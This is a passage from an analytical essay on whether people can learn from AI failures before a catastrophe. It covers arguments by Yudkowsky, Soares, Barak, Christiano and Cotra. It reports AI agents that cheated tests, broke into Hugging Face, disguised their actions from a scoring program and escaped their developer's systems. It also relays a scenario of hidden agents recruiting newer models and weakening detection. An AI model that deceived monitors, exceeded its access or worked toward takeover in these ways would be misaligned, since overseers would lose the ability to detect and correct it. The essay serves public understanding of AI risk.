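Other critics doubt that safety will depend on getting a single moment right. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that continuous progress would give people "more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes and disputes this claim. Kraus (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first ones that could defeat humanity. Without such a break, developers could keep using each generation to help make the next one safe.

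Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made the fullest version of this argument in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, giving his own view and not the company's. He expects companies to give AIs longer and more important jobs as they improve, much as an employer might promote an intern to manager. If the AIs had bad intentions, they would have to hide them perfectly through every promotion while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see a series of failures, each larger than the last. He concedes that people might still explain these failures away, but says humanity would then have had many chances to respond and missed them all.

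Yudkowsky answered that even if AI improves gradually, people would still have to apply what they learned from failures they could observe to a failure that would kill them. One commenter on Barak's essay gave an example of how this could happen even with smooth progress. In the example, AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but only much more capable AIs could take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the AIs that were bad at hiding their intentions, and the methods they developed would have to work on AIs that were good at it.

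The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's prediction so far. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a larger failure than earlier cheating on tests, and it happened long before any AI could take over the world. The agents also tried to disguise some of their actions, but investigators found many of the disguises, which suggests that current agents are still poor liars and so still worth studying. This doesn't show how much more capable agents would have to become before investigators stopped catching them.

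How much can be learned from failures also depends on the time available. Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives this only a 40% chance. If this second-hand report is accurate, one of the best-known defenders of learning beforehand now expects less time for it than he once did.

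### Learning from products in use

OpenAI has long defended gradual release as a way to learn while the stakes are low. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, the company said it had once expected AI to become as capable as people at a single, sudden moment. In that case, the best preparation would be to treat even weak models with great caution, as it had done with GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. Barak made a related argument in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, that no single brilliant idea would make AI safe and so several imperfect layers of defence were needed, both before and after release.

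The flattering version of GPT-4o is good evidence for this approach, because the public quickly noticed what OpenAI's tests had missed. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of its limits. The agents were taking an internal test, so releasing products gradually could not have prevented it. After the attack, OpenAI's statements put more emphasis on barriers, monitoring and pauses in training. Those measures are compatible with gradual release, but by emphasizing them OpenAI accepts that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

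Christiano argues that a company can probably build a valuable product without solving the underlying safety problem, so its sales won't show that the problem remains. Boeing could not have kept selling the 737 MAX without fixing it, but many ChatGPT users complained when OpenAI withdrew the flattering model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to have decades to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs inside them. In areas such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI will have to prove reliable at less important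 decisions long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

Their argument works well for harms that require people to hand over control. A hospital that hasn't put AI in charge of its drug supply can't suffer a disaster from doing so. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. AI companies are also among the first to use their own newest models, so slow adoption by factories and hospitals gives those companies little extra time.

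### An ordinary engineering failure

Some commentators see the breaches of 2026 as ordinary engineering failures. Developers rewarded agents for high scores, gave them some tasks they couldn't solve and left gaps in the network. Unsurprisingly, the agents used them. The obvious remedy is to disconnect the computers, which OpenAI eventually did for its most advanced training, but only after another agent had escaped.

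This reading is probably right about what to do first, and it is more practical than talk of rebellious machines because an engineer can act on it the same day. It is less reassuring about later models. If ordinary training predictably produces agents that look for gaps, more capable agents trained the same way will look for them too, and will find gaps their developers can't see, as agents already did when OpenAI had them attack its defences.

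Both sides can therefore agree on what happened and on the immediate repairs, but they disagree about whether developers will always be able to build the next barrier in time.

### Whether people would recognise a warning

So far the dispute has mostly been about what engineers can learn from failures. Governments and companies also have to act on those lessons, and Christiano is much more worried about whether they will. He thinks the lack of clear feedback makes this institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem less. Even if making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, as *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues, people could still fail to do it.

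Many people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for a warning shot, a limited disaster or near disaster that would persuade everyone to prevent a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would look like a warning. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the world, just as an ape a tenth of the way to becoming human doesn't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. They predict that early escape attempts will look clumsy or harmless, and that people will be used to hearing about them by the time an AI makes a serious one.

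NASA's managers got used to damaged O-rings and falling foam in a similar way, and lucky escapes often reassured people in the experiments on near misses.

People might also recognise a disaster and draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a cleverer model would not have fallen for the trick. Either argument would speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

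### COVID-19 and other shocks

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned about accidents in gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether such an accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform and which have brought little benefit. In August 2025, the research was still going on in most of the world. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, but the pandemic lowered his estimate.

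The example is weaker than it looks, partly because governments couldn't agree on where the virus came from and so were unlikely to agree on a ban on gain-of-function research. They did respond to the disease itself, which nobody seriously disputed, and vaccines were available within a year. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research with public money. And one pandemic can't support their broad claim that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus remarks that assessing that claim would take a whole book.

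Thalidomide is an example on the other side. In 1962 Americans learned that the sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An official at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market, so for the United States it was largely a near miss. Congress still passed a much stricter drug law within three months.

Congress could move so fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had already been working on a bill, originally because of concern about drug prices. The law's best-known new requirement was proof that a drug works, although thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. The case therefore also supports Yudkowsky and Soares' practical advice to prepare a response before the shock comes. They make the same point with the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them an opportunity.

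In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction to earlier signs of danger from AI as "a collective shrug". The reaction to the Hugging Face attack was stronger. OpenAI paused some of its training and let outside researchers in, and California sued. But OpenAI's broadest pause lasted less than a week, while NASA sent no astronauts into space for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. AI developers can test a fix faster than NASA could, which justifies part of the difference, though competitors and waiting customers also gave OpenAI a reason to resume quickly.

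Someone who believes in gradual repair can point to better monitoring and offline training as evidence that the right lesson was learned. But Yudkowsky and Soares want all work towards superintelligence to stop, so by their standard the warning has failed so far.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was the last warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, wrote in August 2026 that it might be the last clear warning, though this was her personal opinion and not METR's. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up the answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Compared with the earlier cases, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

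Cotra expected that by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She described a slower process that might follow, in which the hidden agents recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively control it. She did not predict a takeover by the end of February. The agents in July had disguised their actions to fool a scoring program. If future agents try to fool human investigators instead, people might never see another warning as clear.

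Her figure of 50% is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The later steps would also require staff to miss the hidden agents for a long time and the company to keep handing over work without reliable checks. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors detected an escape within minutes, which suggests that they can catch agents that make little effort to hide.

But her prediction is hard to test by waiting, because a year without alarms could mean either that the repairs had worked or that the agents had become better at hiding. In July the first public warning came from Hugging Face, an outside victim. If agents stayed inside their developer's computers, there would be no such victim to raise the alarm.
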